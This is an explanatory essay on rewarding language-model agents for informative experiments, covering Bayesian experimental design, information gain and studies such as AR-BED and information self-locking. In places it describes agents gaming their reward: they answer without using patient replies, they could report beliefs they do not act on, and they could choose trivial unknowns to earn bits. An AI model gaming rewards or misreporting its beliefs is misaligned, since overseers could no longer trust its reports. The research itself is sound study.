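*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested how often language-model agents act on what they observe by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them in two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50% of cases. On AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may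 have avoided a ready-made answer because it looked like cheating, so the figures could understate how often they use ordinary results.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked at scientific work more directly by running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. The tasks included running molecular simulations, working out the wiring of a hidden circuit and identifying unknown ions in a solution. A language model then labelled each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, belief update and so on, and linked the steps that depended on each other.

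In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent got a result and carried on without using it. It never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised one because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%. The agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks with a known procedure, where this may do little harm. But they also ignored it in 60% of runs on tasks such as ion identification, where each result should determine what to test next.

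These figures are the shares of runs in which the pattern occurred, not the fraction of results an agent ignores, which would correspond to $1-u$ in the formula. The labels are based on what the agent wrote, so they may miss results it used without mentioning them. Newer models may do better. The study trained no models, so it cannot show whether result-based rewards caused the habit.

A second experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues is harder to explain by unwritten reasoning. They started agents partway through an earlier successful run, with its actions and observations already in the conversation. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On ion identification and working out molecular structures from spectra, the success rate rose only when agents received nearly the whole run. Two steps may not contain much evidence, but the result suggests that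 better opening experiments alone would not have helped these agents much.

Better instructions can at least make agents record their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compares an agent that plans its work with one that follows a protocol for tracking hypotheses. The planning agent tested its hypotheses but never revised a stated belief in light of the evidence. The protocol tied every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Such records may not lead to better decisions, however. In the analysis of Ríos-García and colleagues, the software and prompting around the model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

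### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained small language models that had to ask questions before giving an answer, and rewarded them only for the final result. They use the term information self-locking for training that leaves an agent stuck asking uninformative questions and making poor use of the answers. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, for most runs, but also observed self-locking with GRPO.

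In one task, the agent had to estimate how much a user cares about each of several attributes. Each turn, it picked two items and a few attributes and asked which item the user preferred on those attributes alone. Zou and colleagues counted a question as informative if each item was better on at least one of those attributes, since otherwise the answer was obvious. They measured belief updating by how much closer the agent's estimate moved to the user's true preferences. In a second task, MediQ, the agent questioned a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Here they counted the new clinical facts each question brought out, and measured whether the agent's belief in the correct diagnosis rose relative to the strongest alternative.

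During training, the reward rose on both tasks, but belief updating improved only a little, and the questions became no more informative or even got worse. To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions and the answers fixed and had a hand-written rule or a stronger model do the updating instead. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. Good questions could have earned more, but because the agent updated its beliefs poorly, the reward used for training didn't reflect their value.

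A test in MediQ helps explain where the extra reward came from if the agent wasn't learning to ask better questions. Zou and colleagues replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score by nearly 11 points before reinforcement learning (from 41.25 to 30.50), but by only 5.5 points afterwards (from 61.00 to 55.50). The agent had become better at answering from the initial case description and depended less on what the patient told it. It also stuck to its first judgement more often, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

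Zou and colleagues also prove, under a list of technical assumptions, that such an agent escapes slowly. While both skills are weak, one training step improves questioning by an amount at most proportional to the agent's current skill at updating beliefs, and both skills limit how much belief updating improves. This is close to what the two-cause formula implies for $p$ and $u$. The proof covers agents that start with little of either skill, so it may not apply to stronger models. Zou and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

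Their remedy, AREW, keeps the final reward but shifts credit between the steps of an attempt. It labels a step +1 if it was useful, −1 if it was not and 0 if that is unclear. A question is useful if it brings out new information, and a belief update is useful if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises. The advantage of step $t$ then becomes

$$A_t + \lambda u_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Here $u_t$ is one divided by the number of useful steps if the step was useful, and minus one divided by the number of useless steps if it was not. The corrections add up to zero over the attempt. Suppose an attempt fails and gets an advantage of −0.45, the basic-form value for the diagnostic experiment in the opening example. If it contained two useful questions and four useless ones, and $\lambda$ is 1, the useful questions get +0.05 and the useless ones −0.70.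 A good question in a failed attempt no longer has to share the blame.

AREW improved the final score in 27 of 28 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the score from 18.3 under plain PPO to 80.3 on the preference task with three attributes per question, and from 21.3 to 42.3 on a hard troubleshooting task. Labelling only the questions gave scores of 32.0 and 36.0 on the same tasks.

Zou and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random to see how accurate the labels had to be. Most scores stayed above plain training, but the preference scores were erratic, at 40.0 with a tenth of the labels flipped and 65.0 with a fifth. With half flipped, the labels contain no information, yet the score was still 30.3. Differences of about ten points on this task may therefore be noise, though the gain from 18.3 to 80.3 is too large to dismiss as noise.

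In research, belief updates would be harder to label than questions. Labelling an update requires the correct answer, which a training environment may have but a real project does not. Labelling a question requires only a check for new information, but that check is too crude for most experiments. In the loss-spike example, clipping the gradients produces a loss curve that no one has seen before, so the check would count the experiment as useful, even though the curve would look the same whatever had caused the spike.

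## How can the information in an experiment be measured?

A reward can separate the diagnostic test from the clipping run only if it measures what a result reveals about the cause of the spike, whether or not the result is new. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a measure in 1956. It became the usual objective of Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics in which researchers choose experiments by calculating in advance how much they are likely to learn from the results.

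### From beliefs to bits

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out the calculation. It starts with an unknown, $\theta$, which the experimenter wants to learn about. In the loss-spike example, $\theta$ is the cause. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each cause before the experiment. The *likelihood* $p(y \mid \theta, \xi)$ is the probability of getting result $y$ if the cause is $\theta$ and the team runs design $\xi$. The table of results for the loss spike is a likelihood in which every probability is 0 or 1. Once the result is in, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the updated probability of each cause:

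$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}, \qquad p(y \mid \xi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)$$

The denominator $p(y \mid \xi)$ is the probability that someone who does not know the cause should give to the result.

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Four equally likely causes give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain, or EIG, is the average drop in entropy from prior to posterior, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

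$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_y p(y \mid \xi)\,\big(H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\big)$$

The same quantity can be written in two other ways, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over causes drawn from the prior and results drawn from the likelihood:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(\theta \mid y, \xi) - \log_2 p(\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(y \mid \theta, \xi) - \log_2 p(y \mid \xi)\big]$$

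The first form is the average rise in the log-probability of the true cause. The second is how much better someone who knew the cause could have predicted the result than someone who didn't. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* splits the second form into two entropies:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\,H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)]$$

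An informative experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the cause were known.

### The loss spike in bits

Clipping the gradients removes the spike whatever the cause, so all four causes stay at 25% and the gain is 0 bits.

Halving the learning rate has a one-in-four chance of removing the spike. If it does, the team knows the cause, and its uncertainty falls by the full 2 bits. Otherwise three causes remain, with an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, and the gain is only 0.415 bits. The average gain is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415$, or 0.81 bits.

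The diagnostic test leaves two causes whatever the result, so it always gains 1 bit, the most that any experiment with two possible results can gain. If the test gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, a match leaves the learning rate and the data with a probability of 45% each and the other two causes with 5% each. The remaining entropy is 1.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

| Experiment | Chance that the spike disappears | EIG about the cause |
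|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradients | 100% | 0 bits |
| Halve the learning rate | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| Diagnostic test, always right | 0% | 1 bit |
| Diagnostic test, wrong 10% of the time | 0% | 0.53 bits |

With the error-free test, a reward for removing the spike and a reward for information rank the three experiments in opposite orders. The ranking by information also depends on the prior. If the team had initially assigned a 70% probability to the learning rate being the cause and 10% to each of the other causes, halving the learning rate would gain 0.88 bits and the error-free test 0.72 bits.

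### Expected and realised gain

EIG is an average over the results that might occur. The *realised* information gain is the change in belief from the actual result, so it depends partly on luck, even when the team makes the same choice with the same knowledge. If the learning rate happens to be the cause, halving it yields 2 bits, more than the diagnostic test. In the other three cases out of four, it yields 0.415 bits, less than the diagnostic test.

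Realised gain can be negative. Suppose the team runs the error-prone test, gets a match, and repeats it. If the second reading agrees with the first, which happens 82% of the time, the team's uncertainty falls by another 0.37 bits. If it contradicts the first, which happens 18% of the time, the probability of each of the four causes returns to 25% and uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits. A reward for the realised drop in entropy would therefore penalise an agent for discovering that its first reading was unreliable.

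Bayesian surprise avoids this by measuring how far beliefs moved, in either direction:

$$D = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}$$

This measure is never negative. The contradictory reading scores 0.74 bits and the confirming one scores 0.10. The average score, weighted by probability, is 0.21 bits. This matches the average drop in entropy because both averages equal the expected information gain (EIG) of the second reading.

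When the builder of a training environment has planted the true cause $\theta^\star$, the verifier can use a simpler realised reward, which *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* writes as the logarithm of

$$\frac{p(y \mid \theta^\star, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

For the first run of the error-prone test, this gives +0.85 bits when the reading is right and −2.32 when it is wrong, and the average is again 0.53. A reward equal to the EIG would be 0.53 every time, since it averages over every possible cause and reading instead of using the pair that occurred. It removes the luck of the result without extra runs, and it depends on what the agent knew when it chose the design.

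Rewarding expected gain works only as well as the verifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the verifier assumes a 10% error rate when the test is really wrong 30% of the time. The test's true EIG is then 0.12 bits, but the expected reward stays at 0.53 however many times the agent runs it. The realised reward, computed with the same mistaken 10%, would average about −0.10, because wrong readings would be three times as common as the verifier assumes. Expected gain is the less noisy reward when the likelihood is accurate, but realised gain depends on the test's actual results.

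### Several experiments in a row

Information gains from successive experiments add up if each gain is measured from the beliefs held after the previous results. If the team runs the error-free diagnostic test and then halves the learning rate, the first step gains 1 bit. The second gains 1 bit after a match, when it separates the learning rate from the data, and nothing after a mismatch, so the average total is 1.5 bits. In the opposite order, the steps gain 0.81 and 0.69 bits, which also add up to 1.5. Measuring gains this way also limits the reward for repeating an experiment. The second reading of the error-prone test gained 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 for the first, and a repeat of the error-free test would gain nothing.

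Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, prove the general result. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses $T$ experiments, the total is

$$\mathrm{EIG}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{EIG}(\xi_t \mid h_{t-1})\right]$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history of designs and results before step $t$. All the intermediate entropies cancel, so the total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and at the end.

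Picking the most informative experiment at each step does not always yield the most information in total. Suppose the diagnostic test needs a copy of the model from just before the spike, and the team has not saved one. Rerunning the last stretch of training to save a copy reveals nothing about the cause, because the spike will come back whatever caused it. If the team can run only two experiments, a greedy agent halves the learning rate first and ends with 0.81 bits, because no single experiment it could run next would add any information. An agent that plans ahead saves the copy first, which yields 0 bits, and then runs the test, which yields 1 bit.

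Foster and colleagues found a subtler case in a problem small enough to solve exactly. A source somewhere on a line emits a signal that weakens with distance. Its position has a normal distribution centred on zero, and the experimenter can take two measurements. The best single measurement is at zero, but a reading there doesn't show whether the source is to the left or the right, so the experimenter has to pick a side at random for the second. The policy they trained measured first at about −0.4 and then searched to the right, which yielded more information in total than starting at zero.

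Rewarding each step separately would therefore undervalue the preparatory work common in research, such as saving checkpoints and adding measurements. Adding up the gains over several steps fixes this, but brings back some of the delay and noise of waiting for a final score.

### Why EIG is expensive to compute

In the loss-spike example, EIG is a sum over four causes and two results. In most real problems, $\theta$ is a set of continuous parameters and the result is a long list of measurements, so no one can add up every possibility. The usual approach is to simulate. The program draws $N$ values of $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a result for each, and averages the second form of EIG. That form contains $p(y \mid \xi)$, which is itself an average over all the values of $\theta$ and is different for every simulated result. Each of the $N$ results therefore needs $M$ further draws:

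$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_n, \xi)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta'_m, \xi)}$$

The computation required grows in proportion to $N \times M$. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error of this nested average falls at best as the amount of computation to the power −2/3, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also too high on average for any finite $M$. When an experiment has only a few possible results, the program can avoid the nested average by computing $p(y \mid \xi)$ once for each result and reusing it.

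The traditional method repeats this calculation for many candidate designs, runs the best one, updates the posterior, and starts again. This is slow, and it is greedy because it considers only the next experiment. Planning ahead by brute force is even slower because each future experiment adds another layer of averaging. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when planning $T$ experiments, the error with $n$ samples shrinks only as $n^{-1/(T+1)}$. For five experiments, a tenfold reduction in error takes a million times as many samples.

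Deep Adaptive Design moves the computation to a training phase before the first real experiment. Foster and colleagues trained a neural network that takes in the history so far and outputs the next design. In each round of training, they drew a true value $\theta_0$ from the prior, let the network run $T$ simulated experiments on it, and adjusted the network to increase

$$\log\frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi)}$$

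Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_L$ are decoys, also drawn from the prior. The formula is large when the true value explains the experimental record much better than the decoys do. Its average never exceeds the total EIG and approaches it as $L$ grows, so raising the average raises a guaranteed minimum for the EIG. This does not require computing a posterior. However, the formula cannot exceed $\log(L+1)$, which is 10 bits with 1,023 decoys.

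On a task of locating two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements, the trained network gathered at least about a fifth more information than the best alternative Foster and colleagues tried. Not counting training, it chose all 30 designs in 0.047 seconds, while a method that optimised each step separately took 8,963 seconds (about two and a half hours). *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) notes that such training takes a lot of computation, but that this is spread over every later use.

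Deep Adaptive Design works by following gradients through the designs, so it can tune a continuous quantity, such as where to place a sensor, but not choose between clipping and a diagnostic test. Blau and colleagues removed that restriction by using reinforcement learning. They also split the line-up formula into a reward for each experiment:

$$r_t = \log\left(p(y_t \mid \theta_0, \xi_t)\,\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}\right)$$

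The verifier calculates $S_t$ by working out how probable all the results up to step $t$ would be if each value in the line-up were true, then adding up these probabilities. Suppose the learning rate caused the loss spike and the line-up contains each of the four causes once. A match on the diagnostic test reduces $S$ from 4 to 2, which earns 1 bit. Halving the learning rate then reduces $S$ from 2 to 1, which earns another bit. The rewards add up to exactly the line-up score for the whole sequence.

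Blau and colleagues also trained a version that received the same total reward all at once at the end. On the source-location task, this version gathered at most about 9.9 on their information scale, whereas the version rewarded at each step gathered at least 11.7. Both versions optimise the same quantity on average, so the difference comes from how easily the algorithm can learn which experiments helped. Deep Adaptive Design gathered between 11.0 and 12.4, and the version rewarded at each step gathered between 11.7 and 12.4, so either could be ahead.

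Both methods need a model that gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Physicists have such a model for a signal that fades with distance, but hardly anyone has one for a training run. So far, the groups that train language models on EIG have used language models to supply these probabilities.

### Surprise, noise and the choice of unknown

A simpler scheme would reward an agent for results it could not predict, measuring the surprise of each result as $-\log_2 p(y \mid \xi)$, which requires no list of causes. But an agent rewarded this way could spend its time watching random static on a television, because it can never learn to predict the next frame. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

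A research agent can run many experiments whose results are unpredictable but uninformative. For example, it could rerun the training job with a new seed and record whether the sixth decimal digit of the loss is odd or even. The average surprise is 1 bit, the same as for the diagnostic test. Expected information gain (EIG) subtracts the part that would remain unpredictable even if the cause were known. Here that part is the full 1 bit, so the EIG is 0. The test that errs 10% of the time also has an average surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are noise and 0.53 bits are information about the cause.

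This protection holds only for a sensible choice of $\theta$, because bits measure how much uncertainty an experiment removes, regardless of whether anyone needed it removed. Rainforth and colleagues note that $\theta$ can be almost anything, including the maximum of a function or a model's future predictions. If $\theta$ were the sixth decimal itself, measuring it would gain a full bit. An agent that could choose its own $\theta$ could ask which of 1,024 equally likely seeds the team had used, open the configuration file, and gain 10 bits, five times as many as for finding the cause of the spike.

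Even serious scientific questions leave a choice. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere. Each explanation is an equation $M$ with unknown parameters $\Theta$, such as the maximum reaction rate. The information in a result $Y$ splits into two parts:

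$$\mathrm{EIG} = I(Y; M) + I(Y; \Theta \mid M)$$

$I(Y;M)$ is the information an experiment is expected to give about which equation is right, and $I(Y;\Theta \mid M)$ is the information it is expected to give about that equation's parameters. Adding a large amount of the molecule distinguishes the two explanations, while another experiment might only give a more precise estimate of the reaction rate. In tests on simulated scientific problems, Yuh and colleagues got better results by choosing experiments by the sum of the two quantities than by either one alone.

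EIG also covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a faulty chip caused the spike, but nobody thought of it. The diagnostic test would show a mismatch, and the team would divide its belief between low precision and an optimiser bug. This would count as a gain of 1 bit, even though the true cause isn't on the list. If an agent added the chip to the original four causes, and all five were equally likely, the entropy would rise from 2 bits to 2.32. A reward for low uncertainty would therefore penalise the agent for suggesting the true cause. Yuh and colleagues handle this outside the EIG calculation by showing a language model where the current equations fit badly and asking it to propose new ones.

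### Bits and decisions

Decision theory offers a way to say which information matters. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *Action-BED*, value an experiment by how well it allows someone to act afterwards. If $\ell(a,\theta)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$, the expected future loss of a single experiment is

$$\mathrm{EFL}(\xi) = \sum_y p(y \mid \xi)\,\min_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\ell(a, \theta)$$

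and the best design has the lowest value. It is the comparison in Good's theorem, written with losses instead of utilities.

In the loss-spike example, the answer depends on what the team has to decide. It might have to choose which of the four suspected causes to repair, or only whether to use a lower learning rate in the next run, which would be right only if the learning rate was the cause.

| Experiment | EIG about the cause | Chance of the wrong repair | Chance of the wrong learning-rate decision |
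|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradients | 0 bits | 75% | 25% |
| Halve the learning rate | 0.81 bits | 50% | 0% |
| Diagnostic test, always right | 1 bit | 50% | 25% |

Halving the learning rate is as useful as the diagnostic test for choosing a repair, although it gains fewer bits. For deciding whether to change the learning rate, halving it is a perfect experiment and the test is worthless, because leaving the rate alone is at least as good a bet whichever result the test gives. Restating the unknown as "was it the learning rate?" would rank the experiments correctly, with 0.81 bits for halving and 0.31 for the test. But the test would still be rewarded for information that doesn't change what the team does unless they run another experiment.

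Rossa and colleagues connect the two approaches by proving that every loss function corresponds to some measure of uncertainty, and that minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising that uncertainty. Entropy corresponds to stating a probability for each possible $\theta$ and being penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Expected reduction in variance corresponds to estimating a number with a penalty for the squared error. Information measured in bits is therefore also a decision value, for someone whose job is to report accurate probabilities about everything in $\theta$.

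The decision-based version can also be easier to compute. Rossa and colleagues train one network to choose the experiments and a second to choose the final action from the data, which avoids the nested average. In their tests, the chosen experiments often had a higher EIG than those chosen by earlier methods, even when the training used a different loss.

But someone has to specify the loss, and in research the decisions that matter may be made years later. The chemists whose failed syntheses later trained a successful model could not have listed that use when they ran the reactions. When the later decisions are unknown, information about the cause is a reasonable substitute because many of those decisions depend on the cause.

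## Can a language model be trained on information gain?

Several groups have trained small language models on rewards for information, and the models learned to ask better questions. Most of the models practised on guessing games, where the possible answers can be listed before the game starts. The list makes it easy to compute a question's expected information gain (EIG) and to see what a model learns when the list is wrong.

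### Learning to play Twenty Questions

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues used a method they call AR-BED to train a model to identify a hidden animal within 20 questions. The animal is the unknown $\theta$, each question is a design, and the answer (yes, no or maybe) is the result.

Before training, they fixed a list of 200 animals and treated all of them as equally likely. GPT-5 played 250 games in which the hidden animal was one of 100 on the list, and 1,200 half-finished games from this set became the starting points for training. One training step then works as follows:

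1. The policy, a small open-weight model from Google's Gemma family, reads the questions and answers so far, writes out its reasoning and asks one question. It does this eight times from the same starting point.
2. GPT-5 estimates how likely yes, no and maybe would be for every animal on the list. "Is it cute?" can get a mixture of all three.
3. From these estimates and the earlier answers, the verifier computes the question's EIG, which is the whole reward.
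4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and reinforces both the reasoning and the question in the better attempts.

Suppose eight equally likely animals remain. If four of them are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earns 1 bit, while "Is it a horse?" earns 0.54 bits. The verifier can compute both rewards without anyone answering either question.

Kriz and colleagues tested the trained model in 150 games per category. In the animal category, it found the hidden animal in 43.3% of games and gained about 0.48 bits per question, roughly half of what an even split would give. None of the test animals had been a target in training, but all were on the list of 200, so training had rewarded the model for telling them apart. The other categories (plants, celebrities and countries) are a harder test, and the trained model solved more games than the untrained one in each.

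Training the reasoning seems to have mattered. When the untrained model reasoned before each question, it solved fewer games in every category than when it asked directly. A version trained to ask without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

The trained model is also faster than BED-LLM, an earlier method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and estimates the expected information gain of many candidate questions at every turn. BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds per game, while AR-BED took 39.

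### Expected gain, realised gain and looking ahead

Kriz and colleagues also trained a version on realised gain, which depends on the actual target and answer. It solved 34.0% of the animal games, compared with 43.3% for the version trained on expected gain. The expected-gain version also did better on plants and countries but worse on celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%). They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

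The obvious explanation is that expected gain removes the luck of the answer. But the two rewards also differed in another way, because only half of the animals on the list served as targets. If $C$ is the full list and $q$ the distribution of training targets, the realised reward averages

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{EIG}_q + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_q \,\|\, p_C)$$

The last term measures how much the answers expected from the targets differ from those expected from the full list. Suppose a quarter of the listed animals live in water, but half of the targets do. At the start of a game, "Does it live in water?" has an expected reward of 0.81 bits under the full list. The realised reward averages 1.21 bits, of which 1 bit is information about the target and 0.21 bits comes only from the mismatch between the targets and the list. The experiment therefore shows that expected gain worked better in this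 set-up, but not that noise was the reason.

AR-BED can also reward preparation by adding up the EIG of several steps, with later steps counting for less. Kriz and colleagues tried this on an artificial problem with 32 diseases and three blocks of eight tests. Only one block works on any given patient. A further test identifies that block but gives no information about the disease.

A model rewarded one step at a time went straight to the disease tests, and after five tests its results identified the right disease in 30.2% of cases. A model rewarded over two steps learned to find the working block first and reached 75.0%. Each figure comes from one training run. In Twenty Questions, where preparation matters less, looking ahead added less than 0.02 bits per question.

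### From games to patients

For a more realistic test, Kriz and colleagues used MediQ, the simulated patient interviews in which Zou and colleagues had observed self-locking. They trained a new model on guessing games about diseases rather than reusing the one trained on animals. The games used three lists of 50 diseases, one each from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. The trained and untrained models then each asked five questions, with GPT-5 playing the patient. A separate copy of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

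| Cases | Correct, untrained questioner | Correct, trained questioner |
|---|---|---|
| 95 dermatology cases with diagnoses not on the training list | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 |
| 92 cases from specialties not used in training | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 |

The ranges are one standard error across cases. The improvements are four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five more in the other specialties, which could be chance. The probability GPT-5 gave to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% in dermatology and from 72.8% to 78.1% in the other specialties. Together, these results are modest evidence that training on a game improved the model's questioning in a different setting. They don't show whether the trained model can use the answers, because GPT-5 made the diagnoses.

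### A list with only mammals on it

Kriz and colleagues deliberately made the list wrong in one experiment, which is the most useful one for anyone designing research environments. They trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, and told both that the hidden target was an animal. The answer to "Is it a mammal?" is yes for everything on the second list, so the question's EIG is close to zero and training gave the second model no reason to ask it.

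On animals of all kinds, the mammal-trained model solved 16.7% of games, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on a varied list. On animals that weren't mammals, it did worse than the model with no training. It even did worse than the other trained model at identifying mammals, perhaps because a varied list gives practice with more kinds of features. However, the mammal-trained model had seen only mammals as targets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the targets.

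The same thing could happen with the loss spike. If the builder of a training environment lists only two causes, low precision and an optimiser bug, the diagnostic test gives a mismatch in both cases and earns 0 bits, so training would discourage it. In a later project where bad data is also possible, the agent would have learned to skip the one test that could point to bad data. An incomplete list can therefore teach an agent to avoid the experiments that would show that the list is incomplete.

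A longer list helped in some categories. With 200 animals instead of 100, the solve rate rose from 28.0% to 40.7% on plants, but only from 41.3% to 43.3% on animals. A list of animals is easy to extend, but someone listing the causes of a failed training run has to think of them first.

### Whose beliefs define the gain?

AR-BED measures information using a fixed list of possibilities and GPT-5's predictions, rather than the policy's own beliefs. Kriz and colleagues chose this because an untrained policy may predict answers badly or miss some of the possibilities. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues instead used a method called ASIG, in which the policy supplies the probabilities itself. At each turn, the policy lists possible targets and drops those that contradict earlier answers. It then predicts the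 answer to the new question for each remaining target, and the verifier computes the EIG from those predictions.

ASIG also rewards results. This part of the reward covers the current question and the next two. A correct guess adds 5 and every other turn subtracts 1, with later turns weighted slightly less. Information gain alone would not reward the model for finishing, because naming the last remaining target yields 0 bits. Hartmann and colleagues found that their model rarely made specific guesses at first, so they trained it on results alone before introducing the information reward.

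ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on animals and plants, two categories it had not been trained on. A 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The gains transferred little to MediQ, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. Hartmann and colleagues left separating the effects of the two rewards for future work.

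Kriz and colleagues ran ASIG without the reward for results. The model did no better than an untrained one when it asked its questions directly. It improved substantially when it was free to reason first, but still did worse than AR-BED on animals, plants and countries. This suggests that outside probabilities help, though the two methods also differ in whether training covered the reasoning.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used a simpler reward that also depends on the policy's own beliefs. It requires the correct answer, which the builder of a game has. If $b_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the correct answer after turn $t$, the belief change is

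$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

and the reward for the turn is

$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max(\Delta_t, 0) + r_p$$

Here $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for solving the game, which every turn shares, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the belief change, and $r_p$ is a penalty for long games, repeated questions and bad formatting. The method does not require listing the alternatives or predicting answers that did not occur. The belief change equals the realised gain if the policy updates its beliefs correctly, so it still depends partly on luck.

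On a version of Twenty Questions with secret words, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 13.3% of games before reinforcement learning, 24.4% after training on results alone, and 33.7% when Auzina and colleagues added the belief-change reward. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.0%, 16.5% and 24.8%. Some of the extra gain may come from calculating a separate advantage for each turn, because the result-only version used one advantage for the whole game.

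| Method | Source of the probabilities | Is the correct answer needed to compute the gain? | Reward for results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-BED | fixed list and GPT-5 | no | no |
| ASIG | the policy | no | yes |
| Auzina and colleagues | the policy | yes | yes |

There is a good argument for basing the reward on the policy's own beliefs. As Auzina and colleagues point out, a question that is useful to one agent may be useless to another that already knows the answer. An outside model can therefore reward an agent for confirming what it already knew. But a reward based on the policy's beliefs changes whenever training changes those beliefs, and a policy could raise its reward by reporting beliefs that it does not act on. A fixed outside model gives the same reward for the same question in the same position, however much the policy changes.

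### Should information replace results or be added to them?

Suppose a verifier adds a bonus of $\lambda$ for every bit to the reward for a good result. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 when a bonus of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Their idea, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number $\Phi$, the potential, to every situation the agent can be in. With no discounting of later rewards, the bonus for a step is the change in potential, so the intermediate values cancel:

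$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

If the potential always ends at the same value, the total bonus is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. Let $\Phi$ be the number of bits gained since the start of the episode. It starts at 0 and must also end at 0, so at the end of the episode the verifier has to deduct the reward it gave for every bit. Otherwise, the agent is rewarded partly for being certain.

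The loss spike shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent can run a single experiment and earns 1 if the spike disappears, plus $\lambda$ per bit about the cause. The average rewards are then:

| Experiment | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the learning rate | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Diagnostic test | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

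The agent clips the gradients and the run continues if the bonus is small, but if the bonus is large, the agent runs the diagnostic test and leaves the spike in place. If the verifier deducts the bits at the end, the totals go back to 1, 0.25 and 0 for every value of $\lambda$.

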